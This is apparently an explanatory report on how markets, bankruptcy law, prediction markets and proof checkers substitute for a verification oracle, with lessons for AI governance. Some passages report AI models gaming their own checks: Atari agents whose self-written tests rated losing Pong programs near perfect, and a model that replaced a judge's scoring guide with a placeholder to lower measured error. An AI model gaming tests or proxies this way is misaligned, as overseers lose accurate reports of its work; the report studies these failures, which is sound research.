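# Markets, Elections and Peer Review as Substitutes for a Verification Oracle, and What AI Governance Has Learned from Their Limits

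## What is a verification oracle, and what would collective action need from one?

In computing, a verification oracle is an outside check that reliably determines whether a proposed result is correct. Someone who has one can keep trying solutions until one passes. Societies pursuing shared goals, such as prosperity or reliable knowledge, have no such check on whether they are doing well as a whole. They rely on markets, elections and scientific review, which test narrower things: whether a firm covers its costs, which candidate more voters chose, and whether a few referees found a paper convincing. People who design rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also lack an oracle. They have borrowed from these older institutions in setting capability thresholds (levels of AI ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or pause), in third-party verification and in insurance. This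 comparison has no single literature of its own and draws on computer science, economics, political science, AI policy and the study of science.

The word "oracle" goes back to Alan Turing, who used it in the 1930s for a black box that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. (Blockchain engineers use the word differently, for a service that feeds outside facts to a contract.) A verification oracle is useful because many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 works takes a minute with a pencil. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 test of AI systems on open mathematical problems, Adamczewski and Bloom describe research questions of the same type, where the answer is a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm that a computer can quickly test. They add that most open problems are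 not of this type. Most ask for a proof of a general statement, which provides no such object to test.

### A proof checker as the model case

Proof checkers extend the idea to general statements. The best known is Lean, which dates from 2013. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code that Lean can verify, which spares them much of the repeated checking by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Another tool, Comparator, checks proofs from untrusted authors. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as a trusted file, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and is accepted by the kernel.

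A result from November 2026 shows how much this can do. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the power to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to 2.371. The lowest possible power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and many researchers expected it to be 2. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. The manuscript contains 111 pages of new and difficult geometry. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the file stating the theorem for Lean is short and readable. It defines what counts as a program, counts each operation as one unit, and states that the exponent equals 9/4. A reader who understands that file can rely on the result without following the proof.

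Outsiders can also repeat the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the formal proof from more than 250,000 lines of source and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages, both of which accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, takes such proofs from the leading AI companies as correct unless someone shows otherwise, but expects that people may need years to understand them. Shpilka (2026) has begun that work in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, which explains the earlier half of the result, the faster method, for human readers.

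A checker confirms only the theorem as stated. The formal version of the 9/4 result leaves out division, which the manuscript allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields this makes no difference to the exponent, but only a person who knew that could judge the gap harmless. The answer can also depend on how a word is read. Problem 741 of those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks about the "density" of a set of numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI system disproved the statement on one reading of the word and proved it on another, while a third reading remains open. When an AI system was reported in November 2025 to have proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that someone who knew the problem must first confirm that the formal statement was right. Lean's reference manual attaches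 the same condition to Lean's checks, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes it in a checklist for authors. No checker tests whether a theorem was worth proving. Bloom, who picked the 68 problems in the test, calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement".

Checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even against Comparator. A second checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The bug was fixed one hour after it was reported, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes on a web forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem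 that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug outside the kernel led two parts of Lean to conflicting results about whether a certain piece of text was empty. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Listing the proof's axioms was enough to expose the trick, since one of them was not standard. The outside group checked the 9/4 proof on a version of Lean released after both Lean bugs were fixed. Even the model case therefore requires some trust, but only in a few small programs that anyone can inspect.

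Software tests are a weaker oracle. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what the programmer expected, so a pass covers only those inputs, and it matters a great deal who chooses them. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had AI models write programs to play old Atari games and let each model revise both its program and its own tests over ten rounds. In Pong, six of the seven models ended with programs that lost 21 to nil, the worst possible score, while their own tests rated those programs between 0.83 and 1 out of 1. The researchers then added a check that the models could neither write nor see, and that returned only "accept" or "reject". In Breakout, average scores rose for all six models tested, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs each and scores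 varied widely between runs.

### Soundness, completeness and the certifier theorem

A verification oracle has three properties that a merely useful check may lack. It is sound, meaning that everything it passes is correct. It is complete, meaning that it passes everything that is correct. It also always gives an answer. If a check can run forever, the person waiting can't tell whether it will eventually return a yes.

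Within limits of time and memory, Lean has all three properties on the question "is this a valid proof?", but only soundness on the question "is this conjecture true?" A true conjecture does not pass until someone finds a proof and writes it out in full, and some conjectures may have no proof or disproof from Lean's axioms.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no automatic check can have all three properties for a much broader question, whether a change that an AI agent proposes to itself is an improvement. The current agent p and the proposed replacement q are both computer programs. A score J measures true quality, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A certifier V always halts, and outputs V(p, q) = 1 to approve the change or 0 to reject it. By the theorem, no such V can be both sound and complete for all programs.

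The proof uses a simple score J, which is 1 if a program halts and prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that prints 0, so J(p) = 0. A second program, q, runs the certifier V on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, printing 0 if V approves and 1 if V rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own code, and q always halts because V does.

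- Suppose V(p, q) = 1. Then q prints 0, J(q) = 0, and the certifier has approved something that is no improvement. It is not sound.
- Suppose V(p, q) = 0. Then q prints 1, J(q) = 1, and the certifier has rejected a real improvement. It is not complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for the certifier alone, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. Their construction adds a concrete candidate that is good if rejected and bad if approved. Letting the certifier toss coins does not help if it must still be right at least two times in three on every case. Keeping the certifier's code secret makes such a candidate harder to build, but one still exists.

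The difficulty is in guaranteeing soundness and completeness together, since a certifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. A more useful compromise is to approve a change only if it comes with a checkable proof of improvement. Such a certifier is sound and always answers, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

The theorem leaves open whether markets, elections and peer review can work. It concerns the worst case, showing that some candidate defeats every certifier but not how often such candidates turn up. It also covers only fully automatic procedures, and Moser and colleagues place any check that consults a human being outside it. No institution has seriously offered both guarantees for every possible case. Institutions do resemble the theorem's certifier in one way, because the people they judge can study the test and adapt their conduct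 to it. Evidence is needed to determine whether this ruins a particular institution.

### Shared goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

Collective optimisation means many people or organisations working towards a measured goal through shared rules and incentives. The running example here is an imaginary city on a tidal river that has to decide whether its flood defences are good enough. The council sets a budget, engineers draw up plans, contractors build, insurers adjust their premiums and residents vote. They all want the city to stay dry, but nobody can measure in advance whether it will, so the council measures the height of the walls. Height is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, as profit, votes and publications are elsewhere.

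Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people are rewarded for the measure. Moser and colleagues cite a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of four ways this can happen, all of which the city could face. The wall with the best inspection result may owe it partly to a lucky measurement (regressional). Height may go with safety up to four metres but not beyond that, because a heavier wall sinks into the mud (extremal). Safe districts may have more flood sirens only because they are rich, in which case buying sirens would not prevent flooding (causal). A contractor may also learn where the inspector measures and build high there (adversarial).

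The effect can occur without anyone cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated the quality of computer code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The second model once replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software recorded each missing rating as a 3. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference average than the real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore kept the placeholder, even though every part had worked as its designers specified.

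Moser and colleagues show that the same drift can happen under a flawless check if the check has a time limit. A fixed limit and a finite list of candidates make a sound and complete check on the proxy possible. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks and the check counts only correct answers that arrive within a minute. The first version solves all ten slowly, so it scores 0. The second solves one quickly and eight slowly, and gets one wrong. It scores 1, so the check rightly approves it as an improvement on the proxy. After five such rounds, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. This is a closer parallel to institutions than the impossibility theorem is,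 because elections, audits and grant reviews all have deadlines.

### Two jobs, and five questions

A verification oracle verifies that a goal is met, and by doing so provides a termination signal, a sign that the process should stop. Without an oracle, the process needs another signal to stop, which may not show whether the goal was met. In the test that Adamczewski and Bloom ran, an AI system stopped working on a problem when Lean accepted its solution, or when it had spent $300 or 72 hours. Four of the five systems solved nothing and the fifth, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the problems, so the budget ended nearly every attempt without showing whether the conjecture was true. Human institutions also often end a process without verifying the result. A court of last resort is an external arbiter, a body independent of the parties whose verdict they must accept, and its ruling closes a case even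 if the ruling is mistaken. A process may also need to stop because it has crossed a limit, rather than because it has reached its goal.

Comparing institutions with an oracle requires asking the same questions of each. The five questions below are this report's own, and none of the fields it draws on uses them in this form.

1. Is the check independent of those acting? Lean's kernel has no stake in a theorem. The Atari programs lost at Pong while passing, with high marks, the tests that their own authors had written.
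2. Does passing imply success? This is soundness, measured against the goal itself and not against the proxy.
3. Is the verdict a yes or a no? A price or a citation count is a matter of degree, and somebody still has to decide what level is enough.
4. Does the verdict come in time to act on it?
5. Can outsiders confirm it? Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean proof. Scientific fields differ widely in how near they come to that.

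The city does poorly on most of these. If the department that designed the walls also inspects them, the check is not independent. A wall can pass an inspection of its height and still fail at the foundations. "Good enough" has no natural threshold, so the council has to choose one, such as withstanding a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Outsiders can measure a wall, but they cannot reproduce a flood to test it.

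Timing is the worst problem, because only a flood can fully test a flood defence, and dry years provide little evidence that the defence works. Suppose the walls fail in any flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year, and that years are independent. The chance that the city stays dry for thirty years is then 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the walls failed only in a flood with a 0.1% yearly chance, it would be about 97%. Thirty dry years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely behind the strong walls as behind the weak ones.

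## What do prices, profits and bankruptcy check?

The walls on the tidal river may stand for decades before a flood tests them. A bakery in the same city finds out every week whether its customers pay enough to cover the flour, rent and wages. Markets test millions of firms this way at once, without anyone organising it. But the test shows only whether buyers pay a firm more than the costs that the firm itself bears.

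### How a price gathers scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who wanted a single authority to plan the whole economy. He thought no planner could ever collect the necessary facts. A shipper knows which vessels sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine stands idle. Such facts matter at a particular time and place, and most of them are lost when officials combine them into statistics.

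Prices let people act on facts they don't have. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin or a mine closes, and the higher price leads other buyers to use less of it, even if they don't know why it became scarcer.

1. The few people who know of the change compete for the remaining tin, and its price rises.
2. Other users see the higher price. They use less tin or switch to a substitute.
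3. The substitutes become dearer in turn, so their users economise as well.

In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because it has a new use or because a mine is lost, and its price rises. Tens of thousands of people then use tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compares the price system to telecommunications, with each producer watching a few dials. Producers don't need to know why tin is scarce, and he considers how little they need to know the most significant fact about prices. However, anyone who does want to know the cause can't learn it from the price.

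A price depends on what people can pay as well as on what they need. In a drought, the owner of a swimming pool may outbid a family that wants water for washing.

### How profit selects firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed that markets can select among firms even if nobody behaves as sensibly as Hayek's producers. When the future is uncertain, he argued, "maximise profit" is no guide to action, because each choice has a range of possible outcomes. Firms that turn out to make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning their owners used.

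Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would get through.

Survival is therefore weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrows a second example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. The example has about a hundred pairs still playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand. (The chance that a pair has not drawn level after n tosses is roughly √(2/(πn)), which gives figures closer to 80 and 8.) These players have no skill, and a company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. Nobody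 can tell without knowing how many companies started out.

The test is also relative, because a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. If every builder in the city uses weak concrete, one of them will still make money. The survivors may not even be the most profitable firms, since a firm that hoards cash can outlast a rival that earns more but pays it all out.

### Harms and defects that profit leaves out

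Profit is revenue minus the firm's own costs, or R − C. The net benefit to society is B − C − E, where B is the most that buyers would have paid for the product and E is the harm to everyone else, which economists call an externality. If E is zero, buyers know what they are getting, and the firm pays the full cost of its labour and materials, then B is at least as large as R, so a profit implies a net benefit.

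Now suppose a company dredges sand from a marsh at the river mouth. The marsh absorbs storm surges, so each tonne removed adds £5 to the city's expected flood damage.

| | Per tonne | Per year (100,000 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £12 | £1,200,000 |
| Company's own costs | £10 | £1,000,000 |
| **Profit** | **£2** | **£200,000** |
| Most that buyers would pay | £13 | £1,300,000 |
| Extra flood damage | £5 | £500,000 |
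| **Net benefit to society** | **−£2** | **−£200,000** |

The company makes £200,000 a year, and society as a whole loses the same amount. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such harm. A tax of £5 a tonne raises the company's costs to £15, more than any buyer will pay, and the dredging stops. But the market does not supply an estimate of the damage, so somebody has to make one, and the profit test is then only as good as that estimate. If the council puts the damage at £2 a tonne, costs rise only to £12, the company can still sell at up to £13, and the marsh goes on shrinking.

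A worthwhile project can also be unprofitable. Suppose a flood wall costs £40 million and each of 50,000 households would gain £1,000 from it, £50 million in all. A private builder cannot protect only the homes that pay. Many households would wait for their neighbours to contribute, so the builder would lose money even though the city ought to have the wall.

Buyers can also misjudge what they are buying. They can inspect a chair before buying it and judge a meal after eating it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for products and services whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even afterwards, such as many repairs and medical treatments. A patient whose tooth stops hurting does not know whether a cheaper filling would have worked. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists,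 and reported in 2020 that 28% recommended treatment.

The foundations of a flood wall are a credence good, because buyers can't judge them until a flood comes. If deep foundations cost £1,000 a metre and shallow ones £700, a contractor who secretly builds shallow can bid £900, win the job and make a profit. An honest competitor would lose £100 a metre at that price, so competition selects the worse wall. Buyers can hire an expert to inspect the foundations. Investors similarly rely on auditors and credit ratings, though the seller often pays for these.

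### Bankruptcy as a stop signal

Profits and losses vary in degree, and a firm can run losses for as long as someone will fund them. Bankruptcy comes closest to a yes-or-no verdict, because a court either makes an order or does not.

In Britain, *Insolvency Act 1986, Section 123* (1986) lists the conditions under which a company counts as unable to pay its debts. The simplest is that a creditor to whom it owes more than £750 serves a written demand and the company fails to settle it within three weeks. Two more general tests matter most:

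- **Cash-flow insolvency:** the company cannot pay its debts as they fall due.
- **Balance-sheet insolvency:** its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including debts that will fall due later or that depend on some uncertain event.

A firm with a £10 million factory, £4 million of debt and an empty bank account fails the cash-flow test but passes the balance-sheet test. A firm can also pass the cash-flow test because it has plenty of cash this year, but fail the balance-sheet test because it has made pension promises it will never be able to meet. The legal scholar Roy Goode explained that the law needs both tests because, under a cash-flow test alone, a doomed company could keep paying today's creditors at the expense of those due to be paid later.

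The balance-sheet test takes a good deal of judgement, as the UK Supreme Court's *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited and others v Neuberger Berman Europe Ltd* (2013) illustrates. The case concerned Eurosail, a company the Lehman Brothers group set up in 2007 to hold about £650 million of mortgages. Eurosail financed the mortgages with bonds, the last of which fell due in 2045. When Lehman collapsed, Eurosail lost its protection against currency movements, and its 2009 accounts showed liabilities exceeding assets by about £75 million. Some bondholders argued that it was insolvent under the statutory test, which the bond terms also used.

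The court disagreed. Eurosail was still paying its debts on time, and its position in 2045 would depend on exchange rates, interest rates and the British housing market. Lord Walker wrote that comparing assets with liabilities was the only sensible test for the distant future, but "still very far from an exact test". He placed the burden of proof on whoever alleges insolvency. The further away the debts are, the harder it is to prove insolvency by this test.

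Bankruptcy does not show that a business is worthless either. A hotel with every room full can go bankrupt because its owners borrowed too much, and a new owner may run it profitably the next day. American law allows for this through Chapter 11, which lets a company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts.

### Soft budgets and zombie firms

The signal also fails when someone else covers a firm's losses. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes how subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit loosen the link between what a firm earns and what it can spend. The more likely managers think a rescue is, the less they respond to prices, even before anyone has rescued them.

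Lenders may have good reasons to keep a bad firm in business. Suppose a bank has lent £10 million to a firm that would fetch £3 million if it closed. A further loan of £2 million would eventually bring back £6 million. Lending again would net the bank £4 million, compared with £3 million from closing the firm, so it lends, and eventually recovers £6 million of the £12 million it has lent. The bank would have done better not to make the first loan, but having made it, it cannot credibly threaten to refuse further lending. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the theory that grew out of problems like this one.

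Governments face the same temptation on a larger scale. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and a day later the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Officials feared that AIG's failure would damage the rest of the financial system, and neither insolvency test measures that damage.

Economists use the term "zombies" for firms that stay in business even though they cannot cover their interest payments. Banerjee and Hofmann (2020), in *Corporate zombies*, studied almost 32,000 listed companies in 14 advanced economies. They counted a firm as a zombie if its operating earnings fell short of its interest bill for two years running and its market value relative to its assets was low for its sector. The share of zombies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. About a quarter of all the zombies eventually left the market. About 60%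 recovered, but by 2017 a recovered zombie had a 17% chance of relapsing within a year, three times the risk that a firm that had never been a zombie would become one.

*Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim, 2026) studied ten economies, including China, India and Korea. Between 2008 and 2021, the zombie share of firms rose from about 11% to 17%, and the zombie share of corporate debt rose from 9% to 20%. Roughly 95% of zombies were still zombies a year later. At that rate, half would remain after about thirteen years. The counting rule exaggerates this persistence somewhat, because a firm must cover its interest for three consecutive years to lose the label. The paper attributes the problem largely to weak banks, which roll over bad loans to avoid recognising losses.

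The share of firms counted as zombies depends heavily on the definition. Rui Dai, Edward Altman and Wei Wang found that only 1.5% of listed firms in the 20 largest economies were zombies in 1990, and just over 7% in 2020 (Smith School of Business, *Tracking the Rise of Zombie Companies*). The upward trend is more robust. *The Rise of the Walking Dead* (Albuquerque and Iyer, 2023) found it worldwide, among both private and listed firms.

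How long a failing company stays in the market depends partly on legislation. According to the Smith School of Business' *Corporate walking dead*, substantial reforms of bankruptcy law shorten the time that zombie firms stay in the market by 25%. An OECD study, *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation*, suggests that easier restructuring and lighter personal penalties for failed entrepreneurs may free capital from such firms.

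### Why a price is not a verdict

Share prices move much faster than courts, and thousands of investors have money at stake in getting them right. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices fully reflect the available information. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with it, also identified the main obstacle to testing it. To show that a price is wrong, a researcher needs a model of the return investors should normally expect. If the model predicts 9% a year for some group of shares and they return 12%, either investors misjudged the shares or the model left out a risk for which they wanted compensation. Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem, because every test of the hypothesis also tests the model. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that a price was right the way anyone can confirm a Lean proof by rerunning it.

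The same ambiguity affects single price movements. A share that pays £5 a year for ever is worth £100 to investors who want a 5% return, since £5 ÷ 0.05 = £100. It falls to £90 if they come to expect only £4.50 a year, or if they still expect £5 but now want a return of 5.56%. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors changed the payment they expect or the return they want.

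The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 shows how hard this is in practice. Technology shares slipped in September after AI executives called for slower development (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked a much larger fall on 5 November to elections two days earlier, in which voters had rejected data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) added worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending to the explanation.

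On 4 December the Nasdaq share index fell another 2.37%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target, that the chipmaker Nvidia was expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and that the United States had unexpectedly lost jobs in November. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) opens with Nvidia, while The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) opens with doubts about whether AI is profitable.

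Comparing several prices narrows the possibilities. Technology shares fell by more than 3.8% that day while most others held up better, so interest rates and the jobs figures are unlikely to explain everything. Nvidia lost 7.81%, but its competitors AMD and Broadcom lost 8.02% and 7.82%, so the late accounts cannot fully explain the fall either. Two different worries remain possible, because an investor who thinks AI will never earn back its costs sells the same shares as one who thinks towns will refuse to host data centres. If the first is right, companies have planned too many data centres, and if the second is right, they may end up with too few. Exchanges can halt trading in a steep fall, but a halt does not show which investor is right. Prediction markets try to avoid this problem by letting people bet on one question at a time.

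There is also a limit to how much information a price can contain. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would gain by paying for it. Everyone would stop, and prices would then reflect nothing, which would make research profitable again. In their model the market settles where the gain from research just covers its cost. Ignoring interest, this happens when

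Var(u | P) = e^(2ac) × Var(u | θ).

Here u is what the share eventually pays, θ is the part of u that research can reveal, P is the price, c is the cost of the research and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side is the variance in u that remains for someone who sees only the price, and the variance on the right is what remains for someone who has done the research. The two are equal if research is free, but if it costs anything, the price leaves out some of what research would reveal. For example, if a × c is 0.05, the person who relies on the price faces about 10% more variance.

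Even traders who know that a price is wrong may be unable to correct it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why. Suppose a share worth £100 trades at £120, and a trader borrows one and sells it, planning to buy it back for less. If the price first climbs to £150, the trader is £30 down. The trader's clients may then withdraw their money, forcing the trader to buy the share back at a loss before the price falls.

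A pricing error from March 2000 avoids Fama's problem, because recognising it took only arithmetic. 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its shareholders, who would receive about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it closed below $82. The gap lasted for weeks. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found in 2003 that traders had struggled to borrow enough Palm shares to profit from it.

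### Are markets faster than the alternatives?

Defenders of markets can accept most of this. Hayek conceded that market adjustments are probably never "perfect", but he thought perfection was a misleading standard. He wrote that nobody had designed another system that left people as free to use their own knowledge. On this view, markets only need to correct errors faster than the alternatives do.

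The argument is strong where those who make a mistake also bear the losses. A baker who misjudges demand finds out within days, while a ministry that sets bread quotas may take months to notice and has less reason to care. Kornai developed his idea while studying socialist Hungary, where the state routinely covered the losses of its own firms. Share prices also respond quickly, as they did when they fell two days after the vote on data centres, but this corrects a mistake only if prices move in the right direction, and investors may have been wrong either before the fall or after it.

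The zombie studies give mixed support. In 2017, zombies employed only 5% of the workers in Banerjee and Hofmann's sample of listed companies and held 8% of the capital. But the share of such firms rose for three decades, and a correction that takes more than ten years is slow. Defenders of markets can partly blame low interest rates and government support for keeping these firms alive, but private banks also chose to roll over the loans. Neither study measures how fast a planned economy closes failing firms, so we can't tell from them which system is quicker.

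The argument fails where the harm falls on outsiders, because the profit test gives firms no incentive to correct the error. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors warned about it within a few years, but refiners went on selling it at a profit. Governments did correct the error, but extremely slowly. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

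### What house prices and premiums reveal about the flood defences

The city's residents can get some evidence about their walls from house prices. Suppose a flood would do £100,000 of damage to a house. If the yearly chance of flooding is 1%, the owner will lose £1,000 a year on average. At a 5% return, a buyer should pay £20,000 less for that house than for an identical one on a hill. If the chance is 0.1%, the discount should be £2,000.

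A discount of £2,000 might therefore mean that buyers trust the walls. But buyers who expect a 1% chance of flooding and government cover for 90% of the damage would ask for the same discount. Buyers who have never thought about floods but dislike the street might ask for it too.

Insurance premiums are better evidence, since insurers study the risk and lose money if they set premiums too low. A sudden rise, or an insurer's refusal to cover a district, would give the council good reason to inspect the walls. But most insurers reprice every year, while the walls have to last for decades. And if insurers rely on the council's engineering surveys, their premiums are not an independent check. Public policy can also distort premiums. In Britain, the Flood Re scheme has held them down for many high-risk homes since 2016.

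A premium also cannot settle whether the flood walls are good enough. An insurer will accept a 1% yearly chance of flooding if the premium is high enough, but residents may not accept that risk. Premiums also do not include the losses of uninsured tenants.

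## Can a market be designed to give a yes-or-no verdict?

In the usual binary prediction market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain by buying the contract at 20 cents or selling it at 40. Trades like these move the price, and people commonly read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

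That reading is only approximate. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski worked out what can be inferred from a price if every trader has the same budget, stakes all of it and cares only about the average gain. At a price of 70 cents, buyers put up 70 cents of each dollar at stake and sellers put up 30, so 70% of the traders must be buyers. Every buyer thinks the chance is above 70% and every seller thinks it is below, so the average belief could be anywhere from 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 49% to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under more ordinary assumptions the price usually stays close to the average belief.

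A single outcome can't show that a price of 70 cents was wrong. Researchers check whether about 70% of the contracts that traded at 70 cents paid out, or compare markets with other forecasts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites a study of five US presidential elections in which the market came closer to the result than the polls 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected in 2008 that raw polls are a poor comparison because early leads tend to shrink. When they corrected for this, the polls beat the market. Prediction markets forecast well, but it is uncertain whether they do better than careful use of other evidence.

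### The verdict comes from settlement

Trading produces only a price, however accurate. The yes or no comes from settlement, the official decision on how the event turned out. Somebody has to make that decision, so a prediction market needs its own oracle.

Some contracts nearly settle themselves. For bets on whether bitcoin will rise within an hour, Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, compares two average prices from the same data feed, and the same figures always give the same answer. Most questions have no such feed. At Kalshi, a rival regulated in the United States, staff check the outcome against sources that the contract names, and a committee takes the hard cases. Polymarket hands most of its questions to UMA, a blockchain system whose procedure has four steps:

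1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is wrong or premature.
2. **Challenge.** For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. **Second proposal.** After a first dispute, someone proposes an answer again. A second dispute sends the question to a vote.
4. **Vote.** People who have staked UMA's own digital token debate the evidence for a day or two. They then have 24 hours to vote in secret and another 24 to reveal their votes. According to UMA, an answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win, and holders who voted for another answer or didn't vote lose part of their stake to the majority.

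Since September 2025, UMA has let Polymarket restrict the first step, proposing an outcome, to accounts with a record of accuracy, though Polymarket describes this step as open to anyone. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

Few questions reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Many disputes are routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. But the absence of a dispute shows only that nobody risked $750 to challenge the answer.

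The vote pays people for agreeing with the majority. Voters have good reason to be honest when the facts are clear, because the truth is then the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. But if the facts are unclear, a voter does best by guessing how the others will vote. Nobody reviews the result. In March 2025, a contract with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. As Liu and colleagues recount, no qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and the final result was still "Yes".

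UMA's main defence is that cheating would destroy the value of the cheats' own tokens, which they cannot withdraw for a week. Liu and colleagues answer that this loss is not tied to what a cheat could win on a particular contract, and that it does not help the traders who lost. A fall in the token's price also makes the next attack cheaper, which risks a spiral. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five accounts held 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen held more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

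### The dispute over Zelensky's suit

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He had worn military-style clothes throughout the war, and a reporter at the White House had criticized him for it in February. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the contract would pay if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit by 30 June. The test was whether credible news reports agreed that he had worn one.

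On 24 June Zelensky came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers, without a tie. The BBC and most other outlets that covered the event called the outfit a "black suit", according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Traders who had bet on "No" objected that the jacket was too stylised. They also had a precedent, because UMA's voters had ruled that a similar outfit he wore in Rome in May was not a suit.

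The question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives these shares:

| Dispute | "No suit yet" | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | – | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% |

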